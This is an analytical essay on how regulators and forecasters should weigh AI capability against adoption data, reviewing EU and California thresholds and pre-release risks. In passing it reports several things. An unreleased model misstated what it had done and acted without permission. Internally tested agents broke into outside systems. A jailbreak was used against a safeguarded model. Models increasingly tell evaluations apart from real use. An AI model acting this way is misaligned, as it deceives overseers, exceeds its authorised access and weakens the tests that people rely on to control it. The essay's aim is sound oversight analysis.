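Adoption data are more useful when benchmarks no longer measure capability well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often *saturate* within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish them. If two models both score 97 percent on a programming test, but professional programmers quickly switch from one to the other at the same price, their choice is better evidence of a difference in capability than the scores are. Customers' choices are also useful evidence when companies have trained their models for the test, because customers bring problems that the companies couldn't have seen in advance.

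Paid adoption is more informative than free adoption, especially when customers renew. A new user may only be curious, while someone who renews after six months has tried the product on their own work and decided it is worth the money. However, firms sometimes renew because changing suppliers is a nuisance. A high renewal rate is also better evidence of how good a product is than of how fast it is improving. To learn about improvement, forecasters should check whether the same customers use the product more, or for harder work, after a new model arrives.

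A surge also deserves more weight when price and access haven't changed. Companies often change them when they release a new model, but forecasters can look for customers whose price and access stayed the same. For example, if a company launches a better model and a cheaper consumer subscription on the same day, usage by businesses that still pay the old price per token may be the best evidence about the model.

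For some questions, adoption matters more than capability. Someone forecasting AI's effects on jobs needs to know how much work firms will hand over, however good the models are. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires firms to adopt those machines.

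## What should regulators and other overseers track?

Regulators and other overseers need data on capability to assess what a system could do if someone misused it or it went wrong, and data on adoption to assess how many people and institutions are exposed to it.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each week. With 800 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had in October 2025, that comes to 8,000 people a week. That number would double if the user base doubled, even if the model stayed the same. But a model that can break into a hospital's network could do serious damage with a single user, or while its developer is still testing it.

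### What the laws count

The EU AI Act considers both capability and deployment when it places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) (PPC Land, 2025).

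Training compute is a rough stand-in for capability, though a convenient one because a company can calculate it before the model is finished. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. That computing power doesn't count as training compute, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold. Better training methods can also keep capable models below it. If these methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, matching a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 2 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the threshold.

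When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. Five describe the model: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and benchmark results. The other two are its reach among businesses and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once a company has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Making a model available is deployment rather than adoption, so a supplier with enough registered business customers could meet this threshold on the day it added an assistant to their software, before any of them had used it. Counts of registered users also miss people who download an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computers.

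The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk also combines capability and reach. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and its impact on the EU market can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. A capable model with few users can therefore qualify. But the definition of a general-purpose model that accompanies the Act's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a plain reading, a model that never leaves the laboratory falls outside that definition, however capable it is, although lawyers could argue about when research ends and ordinary internal use begins.

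The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses adoption alone to decide which online platforms and search engines face its strictest rules. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. A user count makes sense for a law about how content spreads, but it gives someone who visits once a month the same weight as someone who visits all day. A specialist tool that 50,000 skilled hackers used every day would be far below the threshold. The law also wasn't written for AI models, and a chatbot isn't clearly either an online platform or a search engine.

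California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, combines a compute test with a revenue test. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it can apply before anyone uses the model. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the EU's. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer funded by investors rather than revenue would be exempt from those duties while it built a frontier model. A company whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not face them until 2028.

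| Trigger | What it tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ training operations | Capability, roughly | Models that became capable through better methods or longer reasoning |
| EU AI Act: 10,000 registered business users | Deployment to businesses | Unreleased models and unregistered users of open-weight models |
| Digital Services Act: 45 million monthly users in the EU | Adoption | Capable systems with few users, and most systems that aren't platforms or search engines |
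| SB 53: 10²⁶ training operations | Capability, roughly | Capable models trained with less compute |
| SB 53: $500 million in annual revenue | The developer's commercial size | Frontier developers with few sales, and very recent growth |

The revenue test is useful for deciding which companies can afford heavy paperwork, but it shouldn't decide which models need testing. Developers may have to follow several sets of rules at once. METR's January 2026 reference for laboratory staff covers SB 53, the EU's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

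### Capable models with few users or none

Adoption data don't cover unreleased models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

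Delaying a model's release can also hide capability for a while. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI said on August 7 it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public products that August would have underestimated its capabilities.

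Companies release some models only to selected users. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available only in this way when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index on October 28, 2026. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic offered one core model under two sets of controls in June. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, while trusted organizations got Mythos 5. An overseer who tested only Fable 5 with its safeguards on would have learned little about what someone could do without them.

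According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. On June 12 the US government barred non-citizens from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

A model can also do harm before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seetharaman reports that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks.

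### A flat poll after a jump in capability

A jump in capability may also have no visible effect on the public for months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and Fable 5 followed in June. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Falkman Olsson and Edelman compared polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

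This is good evidence that no huge wave of attacks hit ordinary Americans that summer, or at least none that they noticed, but weaker evidence against a moderate increase. Suppose each poll surveyed 2,000 adults and 10 percent reported an incident in June. The margin of error on the change would be about two percentage points. The polls would usually miss a rise to 11.5 percent, even though that would mean about four million more victims. The true share would have to reach about 13 percent for the polls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise.

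The period a question covers also matters. If a September poll asks about the past year, about three-quarters of that year came before Fable 5's launch. Even if incidents became twice as frequent after the launch, the yearly total would rise by only about a quarter.

Polls of adults can also miss attacks on organizations. British organizations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the UK's data protection regulator between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Reports from retail and manufacturing rose from 205 to 296 in one quarter, and those from charities and voluntary organizations rose from 79 to 145. Americans who answered Epoch AI's poll would have had no reason to know about these incidents.

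Blaming AI for the British record would be just as hasty. The regulator counts only incidents that organizations discover and report, and it put most of them in a catch-all category, so the figures don't show how the attackers worked. Reports of ransomware, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, fell from 111 to 102. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told Martin that AI was one of several factors behind the broader threat, and that basic precautions could still stop many of the most successful attacks.

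The evidence from the autumn is also mixed. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) appeared on November 30, almost two months after Epoch AI published its result. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, but that other firms were near the previous year's level. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) also notes that not all firms agree. Firms turn clients away when they have too few staff, so the number of rejected clients depends on hiring as well as on the number of attacks.

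Even if incidents were measured perfectly and hadn't increased, that wouldn't show that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. Fable 5 had safeguards and was offline for almost three weeks between the polls. Defenders were also using similar models. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organizations published around 1,550 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When defenders find and fix a flaw, attackers have one fewer to exploit, so the same capability could increase the number of known flaws while keeping incidents down.

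Skeptics of Anthropic's warnings made a similar inference. Epoch AI recounts that they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The benchmark comparison is relevant to how capable Mythos Preview was, but the lack of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence because it also depends on who had access and what they wanted to do.

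Suppose, using invented numbers, that incidents had a 0.7 probability of staying flat until September if the new models made serious attacks much easier, and a 0.95 probability if they didn't. The likelihood ratio in favor of the reassuring hypothesis is 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4, so someone who thought both hypotheses equally likely should raise their probability for the reassuring one from 50 to about 58 percent. The flat poll would be stronger evidence if it continued after powerful models became widely available without safeguards. Such models could become available fairly soon, since Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

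### When to act

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should concentrate on deployment. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They worry less about how fast capability grows because the long path from a new capability to its effects on society gives individuals, institutions and governments many opportunities to intervene. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design.

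Their best evidence is how badly people have predicted the harms. When they wrote in 2025, AI companions and the effects of flattering chatbots on vulnerable users had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had expected soon had not happened. A laboratory test could show that a model flatters people, but an overseer needs data on users to learn how many of them confide in it every night.

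The July break-in is a problem for a policy that starts at release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent able to reach outside systems has in effect been deployed, even if its developer calls the exercise a test. That is a reasonable use of "deployed", but they would then be conceding that overseers need to know what happens inside laboratories before there is a product.

Acting before release also gives defenders more time. They can use the six to seven months between closed and open-weight models to repair software, but only if someone tells them what the closed models can do. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't take back the copies. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Early action can stop short of a ban. In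 2025, for example, several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The right time to act depends on how the harm grows. Bad advice, emotional dependence and lost jobs increase with the number of users, so a regulator can usually watch for them after release and still respond. If a single user could cause a disaster, or an agent could cause one without any user, waiting for adoption data would be a mistake. Testing before release will delay some useful products, because some tests will turn out to have been too cautious.

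### What to collect

Overseers should start with tests of the most capable model a company has, released or not. The results should include the date staff could first use the model, the tools and computing budget it had, and its performance with and without safeguards. Developers shouldn't be the only testers, because they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The tests are also getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, published in November 2026, METR found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

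Overseers should track AI laboratories' internal use of agents separately. Figures exist on how much laboratory staff use agents, but overseers also need to know what those agents can access, who monitors them and what would make the company stop them. OpenAI says that before GPT-6 Astra was used internally, it went through an alignment evaluation that could have blocked that use. A regulator could ask every frontier developer whether it has such a check and how often a model has failed it.

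A dated log of access conditions would take little effort to keep and would make the other data much easier to interpret. It should record who can use each version, at what price, with which safeguards, and whether a product turns it on by default. Without the log, an analyst could mistake Fable 5's drop in users in June for a loss of interest.

Overseers need adoption figures by sector, because a national average can hide rapid change. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so the measured adoption rate depends on how much use counts as adoption. Surveys should therefore ask the same questions in each wave.

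*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) offers a useful way to organize such figures by distinguishing, for each occupation, what AI could do, what available tools can do, what workers use AI for, and what they have delegated to it by setting up an agent. To measure delegation, the researchers compared about 888,000 sets of instructions written for agents with nearly 18,000 descriptions of work tasks. Delegation matched measures of AI's technical capability more closely than it matched chatbot use. They explain this by arguing that people go to the trouble of setting up an agent only for work it can do reliably, whereas trying a chatbot takes almost no effort. However, delegation was lower in the best-paid and most highly educated occupations, and the data come from people who publish their instructions on GitHub, mostly technically skilled early adopters. A regulator could use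 this measure of delegation to see where it is growing, but not to estimate how many lawyers, for example, have handed work to an agent.

Incident records should include near misses and events that occur before a model's release. The OECD's incident monitor already does some of this, and in August it added an entry on the unreleased Astra model. According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), OpenAI paused the model's development, but Axios reported only a pause in internal activities that didn't meet the new security requirements. An overseer who relied on the summary would have thought the company had stopped work on the model.

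Developers' own misuse reports are more detailed, but they mostly describe models that many people can already use. Anthropic analyzed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could place all of them in a standard catalog of attack techniques. But the catalog had no entry for the behavior that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as letting AI run a whole attack without human intervention. A regulator who counted only the standard categories would have missed that behavior.

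Overseers should also track how much agents are used, not just how many incidents they cause. If agents cause 20 incidents one year and 40 the next, but work four times as many hours, the number of incidents per hour has halved. A developer needs that hourly rate to judge whether its safeguards are improving, but to decide how many emergency responders to hire, a government needs the total.
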